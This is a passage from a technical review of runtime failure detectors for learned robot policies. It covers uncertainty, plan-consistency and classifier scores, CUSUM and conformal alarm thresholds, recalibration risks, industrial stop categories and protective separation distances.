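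Prediction error, one of Ward and colleagues' two scores, did not outperform logpZO, a method they took from the literature that classified 89.3 percent of the runs correctly. This contradicts their statement that both scores outperform the methods from the literature. Autoencoder reconstruction error classified only 61.0 percent correctly.

They attribute the advantage of uncertainty over prediction error to chance matches. Even in an unfamiliar situation, a single prediction can land close to the real outcome by luck, which makes the error small. The width of the predicted distribution doesn't depend on the outcome. This explanation is plausible, and it resembles the problem of taking the best of a thousand samples, but they did not test it separately. It also requires the predicted distribution to widen in unfamiliar situations. Their training may encourage this, because one part of the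 objective pulls every predicted distribution towards a standard deviation of 1, but only on successful runs.

In one failed run, the score was lowest while the grippers were empty. It rose as they approached a cable and during three abandoned attempts to grab it, which were rare in the training data but were not failures. It then climbed steeply when the robot started to unplug a cable that was already in place, before the cable fell. Once the dropped cable was out of view, the score returned to normal, so a monitor that reacted only to the current value would have turned off the alarm just after the accident.

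The result also has limited bearing on learned policies, because a trained technician was controlling the robot from more than 7,000 miles away. Some of the uncertainty may have come from unusual commands the technician gave after noticing a problem, and a policy that fails without changing its behaviour would not provide that clue. Ward and colleagues name autonomous policies as future work for this robot. They did use a learned policy in their simulated block-pushing task, where the uncertainty was generally higher when the block changed colour or slid with less friction, but they did not compare the uncertainty with prediction error in that task.

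### Plans that change from one moment to the next

When a learned policy controls the robot, the monitor can also check whether the policy's successive plans agree. Many current policies output a sequence of actions, execute the first few and then plan again from a new observation, so successive plans overlap. If one plan takes the arm to the left of an obstacle, the next to the right and the one after that to the left again, something is probably wrong, and the monitor can react before the arm hits anything.

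There is a complication. A generative policy starts each plan from random numbers, so it can produce two quite different plans from the same image, both of them good. Agia therefore compares whole sets of plans in a monitor called Sentinel. At each planning step the policy generates a batch of plans, and the software computes a statistical distance $\hat{D}$ between the overlapping parts of the current batch and the previous one. It adds up these distances over the run:

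$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\left(\bar{\pi}_{ik}, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the number of replanning steps so far, $k$ is the number of actions between them, and $\bar{\pi}$ and $\tilde{\pi}$ are the earlier and later distributions over the shared period. Sentinel raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95 percent of successful runs stay below.

On the boxes of unfamiliar sizes, this score caught 99 percent of the failures and raised no alarm in 93 percent of the successes. It did much worse when the policy's actions were consistent but wrong, such as drifting away from the object or putting it in the wrong place. In tests dominated by such failures, it caught only 44 percent. To catch these failures, Sentinel adds a vision-language model, a general AI model that receives the video so far and a description of the task and judges whether the robot is making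 progress. Together, the score and the model caught 93 percent. But the second check is slow. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia accepts the delay because a stalling robot is rarely an emergency.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, a paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, criticise the running total. The total can only grow, and a successful run ends when the task is done, while a failed run often continues until the time limit. A failed run may therefore cross the threshold mainly because it lasts longer. When they added up only the most recent scores, alarms came much earlier, though accuracy could fall. On Agia's own recordings of a block-pushing task, the consistency score had reached a balanced accuracy above 0.90, but in their tests it reached 0.71, probably in large part because of the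 shorter window. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs left alone, so guessing gives 0.5.)

The monitor FIPER combines a novelty score with a score for the policy's plans. For the novelty score, a network with fixed random weights turns the policy's image features into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list on successful runs. The two outputs should be close for familiar features and further apart for new ones. For the plan score, FIPER generates a batch of plans from the current observation and measures its entropy, which is low when the plans form tight groups and high when they scatter. Variance would be misleading because plans that pass an obstacle cleanly on either side form two tight groups but still have a large variance.

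FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores are high. Over five tasks, two of them on real robots, it had an average balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO and 0.68 for the consistency score. It flagged 92 percent of the failed runs, but also 35 percent of the successful ones. A stricter threshold reduced these figures to 72 percent and 16 percent. With the original thresholds, letting either score alone raise an alarm increased false alarms to 95 percent of successful runs. Römer and colleagues still suggest using either score alone, with a more conservative threshold, where a failure could directly endanger people.

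### Detectors that learn from failures

None of the scores so far needs examples of failure. A classifier needs them, but it can learn from them which unusual features predict failure. The best-known such monitor is SAFE, built for vision-language-action models, policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. SAFE trains a small network on the policy's internal features to output a failure score at each step. Each training run is labelled only by its final outcome, success or failure, and SAFE gives that label to every step in the run.

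Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, point out that this mislabels a lot of normal behaviour. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the good grasp counts as failure too. Their method compares runs with one another instead. For a failed and a successful run, it minimises

$$\max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

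where $s_t$ is the failure score and $m$ a margin. The highest score in the failed run has to exceed the highest in the successful run by at least $m$, but training is free to determine where that peak occurs. A second term finds the sharpest rise within the failed run and pushes the average score after it above the average before it. Park and colleagues report balanced accuracies up to 11.7 percentage points higher than the best earlier classifier.

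Scores learned only from successful runs are less accurate on new tasks. In the same study, with the OpenVLA policy on a simulated benchmark, logpZO's balanced accuracy fell from 0.66 on tasks from its training data to 0.55 on others. The accuracy of the distance formula used for density scores fell from 0.67 to 0.51.

*Foresight* applies a classifier to a world model's predictions. It starts from V-JEPA 2, a model pretrained on internet video, keeps the image encoder fixed and trains a predictor on robot runs. The predictor takes recent images and the policy's next planned actions, and predicts the features of the images that should follow. Averaging these features over the image gives a list of 1,408 numbers. A small transformer then takes all the lists so far in the run and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. The score is available before the next actions begin because it doesn't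 require comparing the prediction with the real outcome. Training requires labelled failures. Like SAFE, *Foresight* copies the run's final label to every step, but it puts extra weight on early detection.

The researchers tested it on three simulated benchmarks, with runs of very different lengths. AUC here treats each run's highest score as its score:

| Benchmark | Average steps per successful run | *Foresight*, balanced accuracy | Best other monitor, balanced accuracy | *Foresight*, AUC | Best other monitor, AUC |
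|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Accuracy falls as the runs get longer, but length is not the only difference between the benchmarks, since BEHAVIOR-1K also uses a different policy and a mobile robot that moves around a household. The comparison also depends on the threshold. For each method and benchmark, the researchers tried a range of limits on the false alarm rate and chose the one with the best balanced accuracy. The limit chosen for *Foresight* allowed false alarms in up to 20 percent of successful runs on BEHAVIOR-1K, compared with 2 percent on the other two benchmarks. Measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, the lead on the longest tasks shrinks from 0.14 to 0.04.

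Gauge, another monitor with a world model, was trained only on successful runs in this comparison and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.60 on BEHAVIOR-1K. SAFE, which had failure labels but no world model, reached 0.64. Neither ingredient seems to explain the 0.78 by itself. (A world model trained only on successes may also predict success too readily.)

On real robot arms, *Foresight* had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.93 with four different policies. Transferring a detector from one policy to another worked only in some directions. A detector trained on runs of the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ had an AUC of 0.94 on runs of another policy, ACT, but one trained on ACT had an AUC of only 0.56 on $\pi_{0.5}$. The researchers suspect the difference is because $\pi_{0.5}$ recovers from mistakes that ACT does not. For example, $\pi_{0.5}$ might miss a toy lion, pick up the banana and then return for the lion, which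 a detector trained on ACT may classify as a failure.

These figures also give little idea of how early an alarm comes, since an alarm in the last moments of a run counts as much as an early one. The monitor computes a new score only when the policy makes a new plan. With ACT on the real arm, this happened 12 times in a run of about 1,150 steps. The researchers acknowledge that a large world model may take too much computation and time for tasks that need quick reactions.

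### Whether cheap signals can match a world model

A monitor that uses only the planned actions avoids most of this overhead. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces each plan to two numbers. One is the average squared difference between the overlapping parts of the current and previous plans. The other is the overall size of the commands, included because oversized corrections often come before a failure. A network with about 24,000 parameters combines these with the elapsed time and an encoding of the task description, taking about 3 milliseconds per plan. The network is trained on labelled successes and failures.

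Seligmann and colleagues use no failure data. They combine the feature distance described earlier with the disagreement between successive plans. They divide this disagreement by the speed of the planned movement, so that a small mismatch counts for more when the robot is working slowly and precisely. Only persistent disagreement should trigger an alarm, so each update to the running score combines 90 percent of the old score with 10 percent of the new value. This makes the score steadier but slower to respond. After a sudden, lasting jump in disagreement, it needs seven plans to cover half the distance to the new level. Unlike FIPER, their monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high.

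What each monitor requires may decide the choice before accuracy does:

| Monitor | What it scores | Failed runs for training | What it needs from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | How likely the observation features are | No | Observation features, though another encoder can supply them |
| Sentinel | Consistency of plans, and progress on video | No | Many plans at each planning step |
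| FIPER | Novelty of observations and entropy of plans | No | Its image encoder and many plans at each planning step |
| SAFE | Internal features | Yes | Its internal features |
| *Foresight* | Predicted image features | Yes | One plan |
| VLA-FAIL | Last-layer features and consistency of plans | No | Its last-layer features and one plan |
| ActProbe | Consistency and size of plans | Yes | One plan |

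A company that buys a closed policy may not have access to its internal features. Generating many plans at every step doesn't require that access, but it slows the robot down. The methods that do this were too slow for Seligmann and colleagues to use in live control, so they could run them only on recordings.

A consistency score computed from more plans did not always detect failures better. Seligmann and colleagues' single-plan score had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.92 on a real task with blocks, using a policy called X-VLA. This curve plots the share of alarms that were right against the share of failures caught, and a perfect area is 1.0. Sentinel's consistency score, computed from 32 plans, had 0.35 on the same task. On a task with cups the two were almost equal, at 0.97 and 0.98. The feature distance did better than the single-plan score on a drawer task, by 0.90 to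 0.83, and worse on the blocks and cups. Combining the feature distance with the single-plan score gave good results on nearly all the tasks, though often not the best.

Huang and colleagues measured how well their score separates failed from successful runs after a quarter of the run. Averaged over nine test sets, its AUC was 0.76, against 0.71 for the strongest version of SAFE. On tasks left out of training, the figures were 0.74 and 0.65. The monitor did badly when transferred from simulation to a real humanoid robot. Over two tasks of picking up an object, it was right in 11 of 24 runs, more than either competitor but fewer than the 12 expected from a coin toss.

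It is still unclear whether such signals work as well as a world model, because these studies never compared the two directly. The tests of *Foresight* included no monitor that uses only planned actions, and Huang and colleagues included no world model. Seligmann and colleagues argue that forecasting camera images takes a lot of computation and is noisy, but they did not test a detector that does it. Both *Foresight* and the two-number monitor outperformed SAFE in most comparisons. But their margins can't be compared, because the studies used different policies and one scored whole runs while the other scored only the first quarter.

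The action-based scores are known to miss some mistakes. With the two identical saucers, successive plans would agree and the commands would be of normal size, so neither score would rise. A world model can predict where the cup is about to go, but identifying the saucer as the wrong one still requires a classifier trained on examples of that mistake or a person who knows the task.

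## Turning a score into an alarm

All these scores fluctuate even when nothing is wrong. A monitor has to turn the fluctuating score into a yes-or-no decision about whether to stop the robot. Its designer must choose how much to smooth the score, where to put the threshold and when an alarm may end.

These choices can turn a good score into a poor alarm. In the lunar-lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, PEDM separated faulty steps from normal ones better than seven other detectors, with an average matched AUC of 0.87 over nine kinds of fault. It also had the longest average delay, 272 steps out of a possible 334, with runs without an alarm counted as 334. The threshold was the highest score in the held-out normal data, and the scores during a fault often stayed below it until late in the episode. When the fault changed the effect of a single engine command, PEDM never raised an alarm.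 A short delay is not enough to make a detector useful, however. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector that immediately flags every run has an excellent detection time but no practical use.

### Smoothing, accumulating and latching

A moving average is the simplest treatment for noise. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging 25 readings cuts their spread to a fifth, so the designer can set a lower threshold. But a single reading 10 units above normal raises the average by only 0.4, so a short, sharp event may go undetected. Ward and colleagues gave the latest of their 50 samples the most weight, which reduces the delay from averaging but leaves some extra noise.

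The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a rule from 1954 that adds up small deviations until they amount to something. With $e_t$ for the score at time $t$, it is

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

During normal operation, the score averages $\nu$, and the slack term $k$ makes the sum $g_t$ shrink. The monitor raises an alarm when $g_t$ reaches a threshold $b$.

In an invented example, $\nu = 1$, $k = 0.5$ and $b = 4$. A stray reading of 4 adds 2.5 to the sum, which the next five normal steps remove. A fault that holds the score at 2 adds 0.5 at every step, so it raises the alarm at the eighth. A plain threshold high enough to ignore the stray reading would miss this fault. But a knock that lifts the score to 3 for two steps adds only 3 to the sum and raises no alarm. CUSUM is therefore better at detecting worn joints and drifting sensors than collisions.

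CUSUM can't make up for a score that contains little information. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* describes a test in which random noise kept its strength but became correlated from one step to the next. Using CUSUM, a detector built on time-series statistics raised an alarm after about 20 steps, while PEDM took 200 because its one-step errors hardly changed (its AUC was 0.51). In the lunar-lander benchmark, CUSUM on a simpler statistic had an average matched AUC of 0.495, which is no better than guessing.

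The way the sum is calculated also affects the false alarm rate. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aims for false alarms in 1 percent of normal episodes and sets its threshold using the highest sum from each held-out episode. In the printed algorithm, these calibration sums can fall below zero, but the live sum is reset to zero instead. The same errors therefore give a live sum at least as high as the calibration sum, so the true false alarm rate may be above 1 percent. The rule also has no slack term, so ordinary noise can push the sum up over a long episode.

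After crossing the threshold, the score may drop below it again, as it did in the cable-handling run once the dropped cable had left the camera's view. A latch keeps the alarm on and the fallback active until a person or a separate check of the scene clears the alarm. Without a latch, a score that fluctuates around the threshold could make an arm stop and restart several times a second.

Detectors differ in what they do after an alarm. The 2024 detector halts the run. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, reset their CUSUM to zero and keep monitoring, so one drive can produce several alarms. This works for counting unusual episodes. But when a gripper has closed on a hand, resetting the sum must not release the latch, because the sum returns to zero whether or not the hand is free.

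### A threshold from normal runs

Conformal prediction replaces a guessed threshold with a counting argument. The designer records $n$ normal runs that played no part in training, reduces each to one number, usually its highest score, and sorts the numbers from lowest to highest. Now a further normal run arrives. If nothing distinguishes it from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. (This assumes no ties.)

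Suppose the threshold is the score ranked $r$ among the original $n$. The new score exceeds it if it lands in one of the top $n+1-r$ places, so the chance of a false alarm is

$$\frac{n+1-r}{n+1}$$

To keep this at or below a chosen rate $\alpha$, $r$ must be at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$. Ranks are whole numbers, so the designer rounds up:

$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Ward and colleagues had seven runs. At an 85 percent level, $8 \times 0.85 = 6.8$ rounds up to 7, so the threshold is the largest of the seven scores, which guarantees a false alarm rate of at most one in eight, or 12.5 percent. At a 90 percent level, $8 \times 0.90 = 7.2$ rounds up to 8, but there is no eighth score. No finite threshold can guarantee that level, so the only way to meet it is never to raise an alarm. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 1 percent requires $(n+1) \times 0.99 \leq n$, or at least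 99 runs.

Some published thresholds omit the "+1". *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) does this openly and calls its level approximate. With hundreds of runs the difference is negligible. With seven runs, the uncorrected formula at 90 percent returns the largest score as the threshold, which bounds the false-alarm rate at 12.5 percent rather than the intended 10 percent.

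The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of normal runs that the designer might have recorded. One particular set can be unlucky. The largest of seven scores is too low to keep false alarms under 25 percent if all seven happened to come from the lowest three-quarters of normal scores, and the chance of that is $0.75^7$, or about 13 percent. A designer who wants 95 percent confidence in the threshold actually installed needs roughly three times as many runs:

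| False alarm rate per run | Normal runs for the average guarantee | Normal runs for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These are the minimum numbers of runs, and they require setting the threshold at the largest score. With more runs, the threshold can be set at a lower-ranked score, which depends less on a single odd recording. The guarantee applies only to false alarms.

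### A threshold that changes during the task

Römer and colleagues call a constant threshold based on each run's maximum simple but conservative. The phase with the largest errors sets the threshold for the whole task. In the ball-lifting test, for example, the normal pick-up produced larger errors than the elbow fault. A threshold of 1.8 during the pick-up and 0.8 afterwards might have caught the fault.

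Functional conformal prediction builds such a threshold while keeping the guarantee for the run as a whole. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), the paper that introduced FAIL-Detect, uses it, as do *SAFE* (2025) and *Foresight*. The designer first computes the average normal score $\mu_t$ at every time step and picks a width profile $w_t$, which is larger where normal runs vary more. Each calibration run is then reduced to its worst departure from the average:

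$$D_i = \max_t \frac{s_{i,t} - \mu_t}{w_t}$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the score of run $i$ at time $t$. These departures are single numbers again, so the ranking rule applies to them unchanged. If $D^*$ is the departure at rank $r$, the threshold at time $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + D^* w_t$$

Because $D_i$ covers the entire run, $\alpha$ limits the chance that a successful run raises any alarm at all, from start to finish.

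This flexibility requires more data because Römer and colleagues compute the average from one set of normal runs and the departures from another. With 20 runs split evenly, only 10 remain for the ranking, so the lowest possible false alarm rate rises from 1 in 21 to 1 in 11. Like the drift correction, the threshold varies with elapsed time, which suits fixed cycles better than handovers.

### When tomorrow's runs are different

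The ranking argument relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the runs, including the new one, would not change any of the probabilities. This requires that nothing about the new run depends on the fact that it came last.

Errors at single time steps are almost never exchangeable, because each one usually resembles the error a tenth of a second earlier. Prashant and colleagues nevertheless calibrate on consecutive transitions. Ward and colleagues explain that reducing each run to a single number avoids this problem, but the runs must still be exchangeable. They list changing conditions, operator behaviour, worn hardware and sensor drift as reasons why the runs may not be.

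Wear pushes scores in one direction. If the scores of normal runs follow a bell curve and a loosening joint raises them all by one standard deviation, a threshold set for 1 percent false alarms gives about 9 percent. Staff would probably notice that increase, but a change that lowers the scores is harder to spot. New lighting might make the camera images more uniform and the prediction errors smaller, which would reduce false alarms but might also hide real faults. A new operator who offers the cup faster, or from the other side, can move the scores either way. In all these cases the formula still returns a threshold, but its stated false alarm rate is no longer valid.

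Choosing $\alpha$ after looking at the labelled test results also breaks the argument, and the resulting accuracy is then a best case.

### Alarms in a working shift

A monitor that makes 10 decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If 0.1 percent of normal decisions raise a false alarm, the shift has 288 false alarms, or one every 100 seconds on average. If instead 0.1 percent of complete 30-second handovers raise a false alarm, the shift's 960 handovers produce about one.

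Errors cluster in time, so the 288 alarms may cause fewer than 288 interruptions. If they come in bursts of 20, a latch reduces them to about 14 stops, which is still a lot for one robot.

Alarm rates per run and per time step are easy to confuse, as Rolland and colleagues' results show. Their monitor tracks the objects in a scene as points and scores how their paths and relative positions differ from demonstrations. One version compares paths directly, and the other predicts future positions and uses the prediction error. The designer sets $\alpha$, the maximum share of normal runs that may contain an alarm. The monitor flagged 0.2 to 3 percent of normal time steps at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 10 to 15 percent at $\alpha = 0.99$. These rates can't be compared directly with $\alpha$ because they count time steps rather than runs, though Rolland and colleagues describe the difference as a mismatch.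 At $\alpha = 0.99$, nearly every normal run could contain a short alarm while most time steps stayed unflagged.

Their headline results average the calibrated scores over values of $\alpha$ from 0.80 to 0.95, settings that would allow at least one alarm in most normal runs. The version based on prediction error became competitive only between 0.85 and 0.99. The direct comparison of paths worked best between 0.05 and 0.15, which is much closer to what a workplace could tolerate.

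Guo and Su use a different unit, the mean time to a false alarm. In a simulated test with traffic that switched between easy and difficult stretches, their detector averaged about 2,200 steps between false alarms. If the detector ran at ten steps a second, that would be less than four minutes. Time is the most practical of these units because a supervisor can compare it with the length of a shift.

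### When nearly every alarm is false

Hazards are rare, and this limits what an alarm means when it comes. Suppose one cycle in 10,000 contains a hazard, and the monitor detects 95 percent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal cycles. In 10,000 cycles it will raise, on average, 0.95 real alarms and 99.99 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 99.99} \approx 0.0094$$

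or less than 1 percent. Perfect detection would barely change this: the share would rise from 0.94 to 0.99 percent. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 cycles.

AUC doesn't reveal the problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the events are. With one trajectory-prediction model, Guo and Su's detector had an AUC of 0.93 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.11, which means that, averaged over thresholds, only about one alarm in nine was correct. An older CUSUM detector that treats all traffic alike had an AUC of 0.87 and a precision-recall area of 0.05. Guo and Su's detector therefore had only a slightly higher AUC but about twice the share of correct alarms.

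Repeating the check can help a great deal if the two checks make independent errors. Suppose the monitor stops the robot only when a second check agrees with the first. With independent errors, the false alarm rate falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, detection falls to $0.95^2$, or about 90 percent, and nearly half the alarms are real. But two checks of the same camera a moment apart are rarely independent. If a reflection caused the first false alarm, it is probably still there. If half of the false alarms recur on the second check, fewer than 2 percent of the remaining alarms are real, so the second check delays the stop with very little benefit.

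A second sensor of a different kind makes independence more plausible. Glare on a camera doesn't affect a torque sensor, and a heavy cup doesn't change the camera image. But requiring both sensors to agree is riskier if a hazard registers on only one of them. For instance, a hand approaching the gripper produces no unusual torque until the gripper touches it.

The designer can also accept the false alarms and make each one less disruptive. If each of the 100 false alarms stops the robot and a person needs three minutes to restart it, the stops take up five hours. If the robot first slows down for two seconds while the monitor checks again, the slowdowns take up less than four minutes in total. Graded responses are useful because an alarm that is right once in a hundred times may justify slowing down but not shutting down the line.

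### Recalibrating without hiding a fault

Ward and colleagues suggest adaptive calibration or refitting for robots that stay in service for a long time. A common approach is to recompute the threshold regularly from recent runs. Adaptive conformal methods instead adjust the working false alarm rate $\alpha_t$ after each run:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - a_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target rate, $\gamma$ is a small step size, and $a_t$ is 1 if the run raised an alarm and 0 otherwise. An alarm lowers $\alpha_t$, which raises the threshold, and each run without an alarm lowers the threshold slightly. Over a long period, the share of runs with an alarm settles near the target, even if lighting, wear or operators change.

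This property has a drawback for a safety monitor, because the rule controls the share of runs that raise an alarm, whether the alarms are real or false. With a target of 1 percent and $\gamma = 0.005$, each alarm lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00495 and each quiet run raises it by 0.00005. Three alarms in a row bring $\alpha_t$ from 0.01 to below zero. The threshold is then infinite, and no score can trigger an alarm for at least the next 97 runs. If the three alarms were real, the rule has disabled the monitor while the robot is failing.

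Refitting the threshold on recent runs can hide a slow fault. Suppose a score averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and a failing bearing adds 0.01 to it at each run. By run 230, a fixed threshold of 12.3 would raise an alarm on about half of runs. A threshold recomputed from the latest 100 runs rises with the score, so after 1,000 runs, when the average score has doubled to 20, only a few percent of runs raise an alarm.

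Not every adaptive threshold moves in this direction. Guo and Su found that driving-prediction errors fall into a low group and a high group, roughly corresponding to easy and difficult traffic. The high group made up between 6 and 42 percent of the errors, depending on the data and the prediction model. At each step their detector assigns the current error to one group and compares it with the normal errors of that group. It sets the alarm threshold for the accumulated evidence from

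$$h = \frac{2}{(r\sigma)^2}\ln\left(\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of recent errors in the group, $r$ a tuning constant, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the target rates of false alarms and missed detections. When the spread doubles, $h$ falls to a quarter, so a fault that makes the errors more erratic brings an alarm closer. In simulated traffic with persistent easy and difficult stretches, the detector reduced the worst-case average delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps compared with the single-group CUSUM.

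The grouping could still hide some faults. If a failing sensor produces errors about as large as those in difficult traffic, the detector will tend to assign them to the high group, where they count as less unusual. Guo and Su tested abrupt changes, which they made by altering recorded vehicle paths from a known moment. Those tests give little information about a fault that develops over weeks.

To reduce the risk, the software can stop adapting during an alarm and adapt only to runs that a person has confirmed as normal. In the adaptive conformal rule, $a_t$ would then be 1 only for alarms that someone has checked and found false. A fixed upper limit can keep the threshold from climbing indefinitely, and a plot of the threshold over time gives maintenance staff another signal. In the bearing example, the run-by-run alarms stay rare, but a threshold that has risen from 12 to above 20 is a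 good reason to open the joint.

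## What the robot does after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on what the robot is doing. An arm moving through empty space can usually stop. But an arm pressing someone's hand against a table has to release it, and a drone shouldn't switch off its motors in flight because it would fall on anyone underneath.

### From an alert to a power cut

These are the usual fallbacks, ordered roughly by how much of its normal operation the robot gives up:

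| Fallback | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The robot carries on while a light, sound or message warns people | Someone has to notice in time |
| Slow down | The task continues at lower speed | The movement continues too |
| Pause | The robot holds still with its motors on | It keeps pressing on anything it has trapped |
| Yield to touch | A person can push the arm aside | The arm may sag if the controller has the wrong weight for its load |
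| Retreat | The robot moves back to a position known to be safe | Someone may be standing in the way |
| Hand over control | A person steers the robot, on site or remotely | The person needs time to understand the situation |
| Cut power | The motors lose power and any brakes lock the joints | The robot may drop its load, trap a hand or fall over |

A more severe response isn't always safer, so some designers let software choose the response. *When to stop for safe manipulation in unstructured environments?* (2019) describes a neural network that decides whether a humanoid robot should stop, based on the task, the failure and how the robot is touching its surroundings. It was 98 percent accurate in tabletop tests. However, accuracy gives equal weight to needless and missed stops, which are rarely equally serious when a person is nearby.

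A simpler approach is to start with a mild response and escalate only if it fails. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a vision-language model supervises a robot's policy. If the robot gets stuck, the model first rewords the instruction, for example by naming the colour of the tool to pick up. The model may take control after two confirmed physical failures at the same step, such as two missed grasps, or sooner if the robot drops something or moves unsafely. Repeated rewording alone never leads to a takeover.

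### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes stops by what happens to the power supply of the motors and other actuators:

| Category | How the machine stops | Actuator power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate loss of power, without controlled braking | Off at once |
| 1 | Controlled braking | On until the machine stands still, then off |
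| 2 | Controlled braking | On during the stop and afterwards |

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the arm stays on its programmed path in a category 1 stop but may leave it in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 0 stop, machines without strong brakes may also coast for a while, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area until the machine has stopped.

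A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so they could move the arm again at any moment. The safety-related part of the control system therefore has to check that the robot stays where it stopped, as *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) explains. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1. The standard allows exceptions if keeping the power on prevents other hazards and the system monitors the standstill.

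A category 2 stop is often the most practical response to an alarm based on prediction error, because most such alarms are false and the robot can resume without a restart. The emergency-stop button should still work independently of the learned monitor.

The stop categories cover only the actuators, so the cameras and the computer can stay on even after a category 0 stop. A telepresence robot described in *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) has a hardware stop that disconnects the battery. This also shuts down the sensors and the control computer, so the robot can no longer monitor anything.

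### How far the arm travels

Suppose an arm is moving at 1 metre per second when something goes wrong. The monitor needs 0.3 seconds to raise the alarm, and the arm then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds. During the delay it travels at full speed, and during braking at half speed on average:

$$1 \times 0.3 + \frac{1 \times 0.4}{2} = 0.5 \text{ metres}$$

The arm covers 0.3 metres of its 0.5-metre stopping distance before the brakes act. At half the speed and with equally hard braking, it would cover 0.15 metres before the brakes act and 0.05 metres while braking, a total of 0.20 metres. The braking distance falls to a quarter because it is proportional to the square of the speed. The shorter stopping distance is a good reason for the robot to slow down after a doubtful alarm while the monitor checks again.

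A person may be walking towards the arm in the meantime. Standards for collaborative robots therefore define a protective separation distance, the shortest permissible distance between any person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. $C$ allows for how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The formula comes from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 revision of the robot safety standard ISO 10218 moved it into an annex that anyone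 claiming to meet the standard must follow.

With a walking speed $v_h$, a robot speed $v_r$, a reaction time $T_r$ and a braking time $T_s$, the first three terms add up to

$$(v_h + v_r)\,T_r + \left(v_h + \frac{v_r}{2}\right)T_s$$

Detection delay is part of $T_r$. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021), for example, includes the time to collect and process the sensor data as well as the time to trigger the stop. The formula multiplies $T_r$ by the combined speed of the person and the robot because both keep moving during the delay. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the example arm needs 0.78 + 0.84 = 1.62 metres, plus the allowances for sensing errors. Each additional tenth of a second of delay adds 0.26 metres. If a monitor waited for a full 16-step prediction error at 20 readings a second, the delay would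 be 0.8 seconds and the distance 2.92 metres, which would make it hard for the person and the robot to share a table.

The formula also works in reverse, giving the highest speed allowed at a measured distance $S$. With $a$ for the robot's deceleration and $C$ for all the sensing allowances, *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) derives

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(S - C)} - aT_r - v_h$$

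If the person is 1 metre away and the allowances are zero, the example arm may move at up to 0.50 metres per second. Cutting the reaction time from 0.3 to 0.1 seconds would raise the limit to 0.91 metres per second.

In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration*, Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues (2022) applied the formula to a small UR3 arm watched by an overhead camera. They calculated a distance of 800 millimetres, at which the arm makes a category 2 stop. The arm runs at full speed while everyone is more than 1,550 millimetres away, and at half speed when someone is between the two distances.

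Amaya-Mejía and colleagues' calculation has a serious weakness because they measure the 800 millimetres from the robot's base, while the definition refers to the nearest moving part. At full stretch, the gripper is only 137 millimetres inside the boundary, and a walking person covers that in 86 milliseconds. They consider this sufficient because the robot reacts within 28 milliseconds, but it then needs another 400 milliseconds to stop, so it could still be moving when the person reached it. They do point out that the arm never extends fully in its routine. In later tests with two people present, the average reaction time was 54 milliseconds, which would raise the 800 millimetres to about 850.

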